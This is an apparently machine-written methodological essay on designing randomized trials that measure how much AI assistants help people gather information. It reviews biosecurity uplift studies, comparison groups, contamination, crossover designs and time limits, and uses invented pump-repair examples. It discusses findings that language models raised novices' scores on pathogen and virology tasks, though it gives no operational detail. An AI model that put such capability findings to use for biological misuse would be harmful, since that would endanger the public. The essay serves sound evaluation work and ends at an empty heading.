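# Designing AI uplift trials for tasks that are mainly information gathering

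## What an uplift trial measures and when a task is mainly information gathering

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI assistant, relative to the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign who may use the assistant, give everyone the same task and compare the results. AI developers and governments run these trials because a model's exam score is a poor guide to what people get done with its help. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of this work and discussed 16 of their studies. Six concerned biology, and others covered cybersecurity, software and medicine. The studies had a median of 110 participants, ranging from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

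Many tasks in these trials consist largely of gathering information. A participant has to learn what is possible, decide which sources to trust and settle on an approach before doing anything an examiner could grade. Uplift is harder to measure on such tasks because a search engine already provides some of the help the assistant would give.

### Random assignment and the two arms

Random assignment spreads skill, effort and prior knowledge evenly across the groups on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from access to the assistant. If people chose for themselves whether to use it, keen and skilled people might choose it more often, and their results would be better for reasons unrelated to AI.

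*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. Both arms worked on the same five laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The internet-only arm could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post, while firewalls blocked AI tools. The AI arm could use the same resources plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

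The AI arm keeps internet access because a real user would have it, so the trial estimates the value of adding an assistant to everything else the user has. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the comparison group always has some technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Readers therefore can't interpret an uplift figure without knowing what the comparison group had.

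A well-known classroom exercise shows the problem with having no comparison arm. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes a session at MIT in which non-scientists tried to find out whether chatbots would help an untrained person cause a pandemic. Three groups of three to four people had one hour, after which they reported what they had learned. Each group had one computer for chatbots, including GPT-4, and could use search engines on personal devices. The chatbots offered relevant information on several stages of planning, and the paper concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

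No group worked without a chatbot, so nobody knows what the same people would have found in the same hour with search engines alone. The reports are consistent with them finding nearly all of it, which would mean the uplift was close to zero, or almost none of it, which would mean the uplift was large. The groups also had search engines alongside the chatbots, and the students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so what they found can't be credited to the chatbots alone. Soice and colleagues were open about the method and called it a "qualitative classroom exercise", but their conclusion about access needed a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

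Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made this objection and tied it to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. They listed three later studies that did compare AI access with internet access. Two found no statistically significant gain, and the third reported a minor gain but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant. Results with newer models have been different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices answered about 5% of hard biology problems correctly with the internet and over 17% when they also had language models. (They assigned participants less strictly than Hong and colleagues did. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions from task to task, and 47 others worked in only one.) A model must therefore be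 able to supply information to provide uplift in information gathering, but measuring the size of that uplift requires a comparison with what people can do without the model.

### The estimand

Before collecting data, researchers should specify the estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, lists the estimand's parts: the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and any conditioning variables. It also offers a sentence template for results, which adds the study period and a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Without the interval, the sentence for the laboratory trial's main outcome would read roughly like this: among people with almost no laboratory experience, assignment to mid-2025 models changed the share who completed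 three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points, compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks.

The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" to "uplift", which is slightly loaded because access to an assistant can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

The estimand includes a definition of what counts as treatment. In the laboratory trial, some people in the AI arm used the models heavily and others hardly at all, but the main analysis counted all of them. It therefore estimated the effect of being offered the assistant, called the intent-to-treat effect, rather than the effect among people who used it.

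Whether a result is statistically significant can also depend on which participants the estimand includes. When Hong and colleagues included everyone they had assigned, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the internet-only arm succeeded at one task, growing cells in culture (P = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The first analysis is safer because attendance comes after random assignment and the assistant might influence it.

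### Four ways to state the gain

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people each try to repair a discontinued model of water pump. Half can use the internet, and the other half can use both the internet and an AI assistant. Each person has up to eight hours. An engineer then scores each pump out of 100, and 70 is a pass.

| Measure | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
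| Mean score | 52 | 58 | 6 points |
| Success rate | 20% | 30% | 10 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 20% | 30% | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
| Mean time to success, capped at 8 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.1 hours | 0.5 hours saved |

The difference in mean scores uses every participant's score, including those of people who came close, but a six-point difference may come from tidier work on pumps that still leak. The difference in success rates measures an outcome that matters, though it treats a score of 69 the same as a score of 10.

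The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other. It is useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 3% also gives a ratio of 1.5, but adds only one success per hundred people, compared with ten in the pump trial. At very low success rates, the ratio depends on a few participants. On the main outcome of the laboratory trial, four successes against five gave a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

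Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the pump trial has an odds ratio of (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or about 1.7. The gap between the two ratios widens as success becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate, but they labelled the confidence interval as one for an odds ratio. Their rounded accuracies of 5% and 17% give a risk ratio of about 3.4.

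Time saved needs the most care, because people who never succeed have no finishing time. In the pump trial, the 20 people who succeeded in the internet-only arm took six hours on average, and the 30 who succeeded in the AI arm took five. The one-hour difference is not a sound estimate of time saved, because the two groups of finishers are not comparable. The AI arm's additional ten may be people who would have failed without help. Entering eight hours for everyone who failed keeps all 200 people in the comparison. The means are then (20 × 6 + 80 × 8) ÷ 100 = 7.6 hours and (30 × 5 + 70 × 8) ÷ 100 = 7.1 hours, a difference of half an hour. Hong and colleagues used a capped mean of this kind for the cell-culture task and found that the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier.

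### The parts of a task

None of these four numbers shows which part of the task the AI helped with. To find out, it is useful to split the work into five activities: searching, checking, selecting, combining and executing. Someone repairing the pump searches for manuals, parts lists and forum posts. They check that a manual applies to this model and that a confident forum post is right. They select one seal from three that might fit, then combine a part from one source and a setting from another into one plan where both work together. Finally, they execute the repair. The first four activities make up information gathering.

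An assistant can be good at one of these and poor at another. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) left open whether the language models of the time taught people better than search engines did. It identified three possible advantages of such models, which can combine knowledge from many sources, adapt it to a beginner and bring up a factor that the user did not know to ask about. A search engine is weak at the last because it needs a query.

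In the laboratory trial, participants had to identify the materials they needed in an inventory that also held irrelevant ones. Those in the AI arm submitted their first requests sooner, but Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The assistant apparently sped up the search without improving the selection. If the trial had recorded only the time of the first request, it would have shown a gain without revealing that accuracy was similar in both arms.

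### How much of a task is information gathering

One way to define the information-gathering share is by time:

time share = hours spent on information gathering ÷ total working hours

The other definition is by failures. Let F be the failure rate of people who work with ordinary tools, and G the failure rate of similar people who receive complete, correct information at the start. Then:

failure share = (F − G) ÷ F

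The share of failures due to information gathering is the proportion that would not occur if participants already had the information they needed. Estimating it requires an additional trial arm that is given this information.

The time share and the failure share can differ widely. In the pump trial, suppose that people in the internet-only arm spend 75% of their time reading and comparing sources, and 80 in 100 fail. Another 100 people receive a folder with the right parts, settings and instructions, and 64 still fail because the seal is hard to seat. The time share is 75%, but the failure share is only (80 − 64) ÷ 80, or 20%. Suppose a second pump is easy to repair, but the parts list that everyone finds first contains an error. People spend 12.5% of their time looking things up, trust the list, and 80 in 100 fail. With the folder, 16 in 100 fail. The time share is 12.5%, and the failure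 share is (80 − 16) ÷ 80, or 80%.

The failure share limits how much an assistant can raise the success rate, and the time share limits how much time it can save. An assistant that supplied perfect information and nothing else could raise success on the first pump from 20% to 36%, a risk ratio of 1.8, and remove up to three-quarters of the working time. On the second pump, it could raise success from 20% to 84%, a risk ratio of 4.2, but save at most an eighth of the time. The failure share is the better guide for questions about misuse, which depend on who succeeds at all, while the time share suits questions about productivity.

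The failure share is also hard to interpret. When the deadline is fixed, the folder gives participants more time to practise the repair, so some of the failures it prevents were caused by lack of time. The remaining failures may reflect a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing or watching, although Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on that lack as a safeguard. Designers also need to define "complete, correct information", because a stack of relevant manuals removes most of the searching but still leaves participants to select and combine what they need, while a one-page list of the right parts and settings removes all three tasks.

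The closest published result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave participants in both arms the key paper for one of their eight task sets, a long design problem. The AI arm did better on every set except this one, where the mean score was 0.534 with language models and 0.582 without. The researchers hypothesize that the paper turned a literature search into an exercise in interpretation, which would mean that much of the assistant's value on such problems lies in searching. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the participants' instructions had an accidental omission, the models refused some requests, and the models themselves did not receive the paper. The result also cannot be used to calculate a failure share, because both arms had the paper.

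### Why information gathering is hard to measure

When a task is mainly information gathering, the internet is a close substitute for the assistant. A search engine would leave participants most of the work of producing a long piece of working software, but if they only have to find out which method suits a problem, both arms may find the same published answer. The arms then differ in how many participants find it and how quickly. That difference can be small even when the assistant is very good, and a trial needs many participants to distinguish a small difference from chance.

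The final output also does not show how the participant reached it. A correct answer may come from the assistant, a web page, prior knowledge or a lucky guess, and a wrong one may result from a mistake in any of the five activities. Participants' own accounts of what helped cannot replace a measurement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 35% of participants rated conceptual explanation as the most useful help from the models, 25% chose information retrieval and 12% chose error detection. But in a language model's annotations of the written responses, correction of major errors was 37 percentage points more frequent with AI access, while independent research showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that error correction may explain more of the improvement than information gathering does. This explanation is tentative, because the interval around the 37-point estimate runs from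 6 to 67 points.

Errors in gathered information often surface late, because a wrong finding rarely looks wrong when someone finds it. The person who trusts the faulty parts list orders the seal, fits it, tightens everything correctly, and learns of the mistake when the pump leaks. If the trial ends with a written plan, nobody carries out the repair, so the error goes unnoticed unless a grader knows enough to spot it. Something like this happened in the classroom exercise. The chatbots left out a requirement that makes one of the routes they described considerably harder, and Soice and colleagues pointed out the omission in their paper. The participants spent an hour asking questions and reading answers, with no test that could have shown them the omission.

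Researchers also cannot count on participants to notice that a finding is doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answers, those who claimed complete certainty averaged about 45% accuracy with language models and 35% without them.

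## The comparison group: what people find without the assistant

Search can replace much of an assistant's help with information gathering, so the measured uplift depends heavily on which tools the comparison group may use. In the pump trial, 30% of people who had both the internet and the assistant succeeded. The table below, which again uses invented numbers, keeps that rate fixed and changes only the comparison group.

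| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with all AI removed | 20% | +10 points | How much has AI added to the tools people had before it? |
| Internet with AI summaries in search results | 25% | +5 points | What would this assistant add to what people use now? |
| Internet and an older AI model | 28% | +2 points | What would releasing this model add to the models already available? |
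| Internet and a human expert on call | 45% | −15 points | Can the assistant replace an expert? |

Even a small change in the tools can matter, because a two-line AI summary may fully answer a question such as which seal fits.

### Choosing a baseline

Paskov and colleagues use "control" for the comparison group within a study and "baseline" for the reference point for comparing studies or tracking change over time. The researchers they interviewed described controls ranging from basic internet search to access to human experts. A trial is useful for a decision only if its control matches the baseline that the decision-makers assume.

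**The internet without AI** is a suitable comparison when a policy measures risk against a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help to novices relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A fixed date keeps small gains from going unnoticed as they accumulate. If each of ten successive models adds two points to the one before, no single step looks alarming, but the total gain is 20 points. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

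No trial can fully recreate the conditions of 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Even if researchers block every chatbot, participants will still read web pages that AI helped to write, and they may have spent years learning from chatbots.

Some studies take away other tools from the comparison group as well as AI. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), an experiment on creativity in programming, people without the coding assistant could use only the code editor, with no web search or online documents. That restriction separates the effect of the assistant from the effect of search. In an information-gathering trial, it would lead researchers to attribute to the assistant everything that participants could have found with a search engine.

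Internet search now includes AI summaries. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 58% of 900 US adults made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced such a summary. By July 2026, two analytics firms put the share of Google searches with a summary at about 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The rates were higher for informational queries, which are the kind that participants in an information-gathering trial would make.

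The summaries may also change how people search. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Pew's data that users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. Part of this difference comes from the searches themselves, since summaries appear more often on longer searches phrased as questions. Even so, a comparison group without summaries no longer searches as most people do. A baseline that includes them measures what a new assistant would change for its users today, but the result goes out of date as search engines change.

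**An older AI model** is the natural baseline for a release decision, since a new model adds little risk if a freely available one gives the same help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar reference point in a template safety policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier. One of the template's conditions for treating a model as safe to deploy is that its general capabilities fall below those of the leading models of a given date, such as early 2024. The template compares models rather than people, but a trial can apply the same idea by giving the comparison group an older model. But a small difference between the groups may mean either that neither model helps or that both help a great deal. An internet-only arm would distinguish the two cases.

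**A human expert on call** is the right comparison for the worry that AI gives novices a kind of help that used to be scarce. Published expert baselines usually measure how well experts do the task themselves. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Novices with language models outscored them on three of four benchmarks, but that result doesn't show how the novices would have done if they could call an expert, who can notice when a caller has asked the wrong question. The size of the effect would also depend on who the experts were and how quickly they replied, so a report needs to describe them, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for any human baseline in a model report.

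### How AI reaches the comparison group

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group get AI help they aren't supposed to have under the trial's design. What counts as contamination depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the internet without AI, an AI summary in a search result is contamination, but it should be included if the baseline is the internet as people now use it.

The comparison group is most easily exposed to AI through search results, because participants can see an AI summary without meaning to break the rule against using AI. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. This works only if people remember to use the tab, and the results can still include pages written by AI. Recording the screen would let researchers count how often a summary appeared.

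Participants can also use AI outside study hours. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and between sessions people went home, where they had their own phones. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm reported occasional use of AI tools, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Self-reports probably understate such use, because people have to admit to breaking a rule. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues therefore suggested letting participants admit to it without penalty at the end of a study.

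How participants are paid affects how tempted they are to cheat by using a model. Zhang and colleagues logged every call to a model on their own platform but could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere. They argued that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. But without a bonus, participants may be less motivated than real users, who usually care about succeeding. An incentive that imitates that motivation also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

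People in different arms may share what they find, which Paskov and colleagues call spillover. Information gathering is especially prone to this because a decisive finding can fit in one sentence. Someone in the AI arm might learn which seal fits the pump and mention it at lunch to someone in the internet-only arm, who then has the answer without having used an AI tool. Usage logs would not record this exchange. Researchers can schedule the arms at different times or recruit people who are unlikely to meet. They can also assign each class or team to a single arm, so that people who talk to each other have the same tools, but this requires more participants because members of a team tend to perform alike.

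Researchers can block AI tools on a device or on a network. Restrictions on a device, such as a managed laptop, apply wherever someone takes it, while blocks on a network apply to every device that uses the connection, including a participant's own. Hong and colleagues used both and also blocked messaging services. Device and network blocks don't stop participants from using their own phones on mobile data, and a list of blocked sites goes out of date as ordinary products gain AI features. For these reasons, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording actual use, for example through activity logs, and defining in advance what counts as following the rules.

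### How much contamination hides

A simple model shows how AI use in the comparison group shrinks the result. Let *a* be the share of the AI arm that uses the assistant and *c* the share of the internet-only arm that uses one anyway. If everyone who uses AI gains equally, then:

measured uplift = (*a* − *c*) × true uplift

Suppose the assistant truly raises success on the pump from 20% to 30%, and everyone in the AI arm uses it (*a* = 100%).

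| Internet-only participants who use AI | Success rate in that arm | Measured uplift | Risk ratio | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points | 1.50 | 1.0 times |
| 5% | 20.5% | 9.5 points | 1.46 | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 23.0% | 7.0 points | 1.30 | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 25.0% | 5.0 points | 1.20 | 4.0 times |

The last column gives the approximate number of participants needed for the same statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. The trial measures only 1 − *c* of the true uplift here, so the sample needed grows as 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)². If half the comparison group uses AI, the trial measures half the uplift and needs about four times as many participants.

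The laboratory trial reported a contamination rate of 4 in 76, or about 5%. That would have reduced any measured gain by only about a twentieth, so contamination cannot explain why the AI arm did no better on the main outcome unless many more people used AI than admitted it.

The four people who reported using AI did so in a minority of sessions. In information gathering, though, someone who asks a chatbot one question, such as which seal fits, may get nearly all the help it can give, so it could be a mistake to count each of the four as a fraction of a user.

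Researchers can correct for known contamination by dividing the measured uplift by *a* − *c*, the share of the AI arm that used AI minus the share of the internet-only arm that did. For example, if using AI adds 10 points, and 90% of the AI arm and 30% of the internet-only arm used it, the measured uplift would be 6 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives the true 10. The result, called the complier-average causal effect, is the average effect on people who use AI if assigned to it and otherwise do not. The correction assumes that assignment affects results only through the use of AI, and that nobody would use AI if assigned to the internet-only arm but not if assigned to the AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting this effect as a check beside the intent-to-treat effect, which compares the arms as assigned.

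Removing participants who break the rules by using a chatbot is riskier. If people turn to a chatbot when they are stuck, removing them leaves a comparison group that found the task easier, and the uplift looks smaller than it is.

### When people will not work without AI

A ban on AI also affects who takes part and what they work on. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether each task allowed AI (METR, 2026). Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of their assigned no-AI tasks.

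Programmers who had taken part in METR's previous study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the tasks missing from the study were the ones on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

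The experiment concerned programming, but an information-gathering trial would have the same problem if participants brought their own research questions. Assigning fixed tasks prevents participants from holding questions back, but it doesn't bring in people who refuse to join. To recruit them, METR suggests shorter experiments and perhaps higher pay.

### Parallel and crossover designs

Each person in a parallel trial works either with or without the assistant, while each person in a crossover trial does both, in separate periods. A crossover trial compares people with themselves, so differences in skill between people don't add noise.

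The saving can be large. Let *N* be the number of participants, σ the standard deviation of their scores and ρ the correlation between one person's two scores. If the arms are of equal size and nothing learned in one period affects the next, then:

variance of the uplift estimate, parallel = 4σ² ÷ *N*

variance of the uplift estimate, crossover = 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *N*

A crossover trial needs (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 times as many people as a parallel trial to give the same precision. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, it would need 40 people instead of 200.

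The condition about learning is hard to meet. Medical researchers who use crossovers leave a gap between periods, called a washout, to let the first drug leave the body. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) used a one-week washout in a study where people inspected documents describing what a software system must do. One group worked first without ChatGPT and then with it, and the other did the reverse. A week may be long enough for tiredness to pass, but it won't make someone forget a useful answer. The study also gave participants a different document in each period, which probably protected the comparison more than the washout did.

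Suppose that people in the pump trial had to repair the same model twice, with these success rates:

| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only, then AI | 20% | 36% |
| AI, then internet only | 30% | 32% |

Across both periods, people succeeded 33% of the time with AI and 26% without it, an apparent uplift of 7 points. In the first period alone, the rates were 30% and 20%, which gives the true uplift of 10 points. In the second period, people who had started with the internet succeeded 36% of the time with AI, 6 points above the first-period rate, because they had practised. People who had started with the assistant succeeded 32% of the time without it, 12 points above the first-period rate, because they had practised and also remembered what the assistant had told them. Randomizing the order would cancel these gains only if they were the same for both groups.

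The most direct remedy is to use different tasks of matched difficulty. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students learned how the internet works and how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The researchers randomised and balanced the pairings so that neither tool always had the harder topic. For the pump trial, the second task could be a pump from another maker with its own manuals and parts. Researchers would need to check in a pilot that people using only the internet succeed about equally often on both tasks. With different tasks, people can't reuse an answer from the first, but they may still remember which forums are reliable or what questions to ask.

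Random order remains necessary, because people get better with practice and worse with fatigue. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of cybersecurity tasks, randomly assigned people to judge phishing emails either alone first or with a language model first, partly to see whether working with the model changed what they later did alone. For the harder task of detecting intrusions, the researchers used the same order for everyone to limit fatigue, but a fixed order makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effects of practice and fatigue.

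A third group that works without AI in both periods lets researchers measure what carries over. In the pump trial, practice alone would bring this group to 26% in the second period. People who moved from the internet to the assistant reached 36%, an uplift of 10 points among people with the same earlier experience. People who moved from the assistant to the internet reached 32%, so 6 points carried over from the assistant. The crossover was attractive because it needed fewer participants, and adding a third group gives up part of that saving.

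For a task that depends on one or two facts, a parallel trial is usually safer. A crossover works better with many short questions, where the answer to one doesn't help with the next. In either case, researchers can let the comparison group use the assistant after the study, which *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for fairness. People who know they will get access later may also be less tempted to use the assistant during the study.

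### What practitioners have found

The study by Paskov and colleagues, led from the research organisation RAND, is the fullest account of how these problems arise in practice. The team contacted 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two researchers independently coded every transcript, and the team grouped the codes into nine challenges and nine kinds of solution. Three of the studies discussed were not expected to be published, so the interviews cover experience that outsiders could not otherwise learn about. However, 14 of the interviewees worked at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. Interviews can also show that a problem occurs without showing how often it changes a result.

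The team considered changing models the only problem unique to language models. A developer can alter a model during a trial without announcing it, and one interviewee had seen the same model start to refuse more requests. If the change reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison with the internet-only arm can remain fair, but the estimate then covers a mixture of versions. People in the same arm receive different treatments if the change reaches only some of them. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. Zhang and colleagues instead added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through their data collection, to imitate real conditions. Only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results.

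The baseline changes over time as open models improve and everyday tools acquire AI features. Interviewees proposed that researchers state which earlier tool the assistant replaces and agree on standard sets of tools for comparison groups in common settings. A standard set would make trials easier to compare, but it would gradually stop resembling what people use. A trial with the resources for a third arm could give one comparison group the standard set and another the tools people currently use.

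Paskov and colleagues also describe a trade-off between realism and control. Long studies in ordinary workplaces resemble real use but give participants more chances to share findings or open a chatbot. Short laboratory studies limit these problems but may not reflect how people really work. In either setting, researchers can hide group assignments from graders but rarely from participants, so some of the measured effect may come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

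Uneven skill with AI can also distort the comparison. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from an assistant, but to do better after six months of learning to use one. Proposed remedies include measuring this skill at recruitment, balancing it between the arms and training everyone. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training with language models before assigning them to arms. This kept the arms comparable, but it also taught people in the internet-only arm to use tools they then had to avoid for eight weeks.

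## How time limits and users' skill change the measured gain

The choice of comparison group determines what information participants could find without the assistant. They find more of it when they have more time, and the assistant adds more when they use it well. Trials of the same assistant on the same task can therefore measure a large gain or almost none.

### A model of search time

Suppose a task needs 20 facts. Someone with only the internet finds each fact, independently of the others, at a rate of 0.1 per hour. Someone who also has an AI assistant finds each at 0.3 per hour. If the rates stay constant, the chance that a given fact is still missing after *T* hours is exp(−rate × *T*), so:

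average share of facts found = 1 − exp(−rate × *T*)

chance of having all 20 facts = (1 − exp(−rate × *T*))²⁰

| Time limit | Share found, internet only | Share found, with AI | Uplift | All 20 found, internet only | All 20 found, with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 39% | 78% | 38 points | about 0% | 0.6% | 0.6 points |
| 10 hours | 63% | 95% | 32 points | 0.01% | 36% | 36 points |
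| 20 hours | 86% | 99.8% | 13 points | 5% | 95% | 90 points |
| 40 hours | 98% | about 100% | 2 points | 69% | about 100% | 31 points |
| 80 hours | about 100% | about 100% | under 0.1 points | 99.3% | about 100% | 0.7 points |

The assistant triples the speed of search in every row, but the uplift ranges from almost nothing to 90 points. If graders give credit for each fact, the gap is widest after about five and a half hours, then closes as both arms find nearly everything. If they count only complete sets, the assistant appears to make almost no difference in a five-hour trial but a very large one in a 20-hour trial. The risk ratio for complete sets is even less stable, falling from about 3,500 at ten hours to 17 at 20 hours and 1.4 at 40 hours.

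The pass mark affects the measured uplift as much as the time limit does. At 20 hours, 88% of the internet-only arm would have at least 16 of the 20 facts, 48% at least 18, and 5% all 20. Nearly everyone in the AI arm would pass at the two lower marks, so the uplift would be 12 percentage points with a pass mark of 16 and 52 points with a pass mark of 18. With a pass mark of 20, it would be 90 points.

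Complete sets take so long because the last few facts take the longest to find. While *k* facts are missing, the average wait for the next one is 1 ÷ (0.1 × *k*) hours without AI, which is half an hour for the first fact and ten hours for the last. The 20 waits add up to an average of 36 hours without AI and 12 hours with it. This threefold saving doesn't depend on the pass mark or the time limit, which makes time to completion an attractive outcome, but the trial has to run long enough for most people in both arms to finish.

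Researchers should set a trial's time limit to match the situation they want to learn about. A technician with a broken pump may have an afternoon, while someone planning serious harm may have months. If everything that person needs is public, they might eventually find all of it without AI, so the assistant would mainly change how long the search takes and whether they give up before it ends.

### What the search model leaves out

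The formula's most important omission is false findings, since it treats every fact someone finds as true. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the facts found with the assistant is false and nobody notices, while everything the internet-only arm finds is true. The AI arm's chance of having 20 true facts is then multiplied by 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. At 20 hours it is 64%, still far above the other arm's 5%. At 40 hours it is 67% against 69%, so an assistant that triples the speed of search makes success slightly less likely, because extra time doesn't correct errors that nobody suspects. A real trial could go either way, since web pages contain errors too and people with time to spare may check what they find.

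Some facts may also be missing from the internet, or appear only in sources that a beginner can't understand. Extra time then does little for the internet-only arm, and the gap may never close. Facts often depend on each other, so people may need to learn one before they know to look for the next. The model also covers only gathering the facts, not combining them into a plan or carrying it out.

### An experiment that varied the time limit

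Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly assigned both the time limit and access to AI. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. People in an untimed pilot took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers set limits of 10 and 30 minutes. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some had it only for the first or last third of the time, and others had none.

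With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout averaged 3.49 points on their essays, those who had it only at the start averaged 3.80, and those without it averaged 2.75. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored lower than those who began on their own. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal, but it was only a trend. There is stronger evidence that the effect of access depended on the time available (P < 0.001). Extra time improved scores far more for people who started alone than for those who started with the chatbot.

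Under the search model, the gain shrinks as the time limit grows, but it can reverse only if the assistant introduces errors. Zhi and colleagues suggest a different cause for the reversal, which is that people who had the chatbot from the start took in less of the material they needed to weigh. With 30 minutes, they remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Everyone received the documents, so the experiment covered checking, selecting and combining information but not searching for it. The chatbot might have kept its advantage for longer on a task that also required a search.

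Each additional time limit tested this way needs its own participants. Researchers can use fewer participants by collecting provisional answers during one long session and calculating the uplift at each point. The two methods give slightly different results, since people who know they have 13 hours may spend the first two reading, while people with a two-hour limit would start writing.

### Novices with hours to work

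Zhang and colleagues used such checkpoints in their study of computer-based biology tasks. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. The 57 novices worked on eight benchmarks. The time limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the benchmarks, four to six hours on three others and 13 hours on the long design problem. Participants could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

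The AI arm's scores rose over time on most of the benchmarks, while the internet-only arm's scores stayed largely flat. Under the search model, slow searchers should eventually have caught up. The difficulty of the sources may explain why they didn't, since one person in the internet-only arm wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. A longer time limit would not have closed the gap for people in that position.

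On a virology test, the mean score was 0.277 with language models and 0.051 without them. On a test about working with human pathogens, it was 0.413 with them and 0.104 without. Participants had to select every correct statement from a list, and a strict pass mark can exaggerate a gain, as the 20-fact example showed. But the AI arm also did better when the researchers gave partial credit, so strict scoring cannot fully explain the gain.

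The main odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) pools all the benchmarks and adjusts for variability. The results on the written and multiple-choice tests came from ten people without science backgrounds, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals, however many questions each answered.

Time limits also affect the comparison with experts. Novices with language models beat experts on the pathogen test (0.413 against 0.310) and the virology test (0.277 against 0.222), but scored lower on a test of molecular biology methods (0.253 against 0.325). The novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, three to six times as long as the experts, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time. Experts with the same models might also have scored higher than either group.

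The best language models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. The novices therefore had access to enough knowledge to do much better than they did.

### How a strong model failed to help the public

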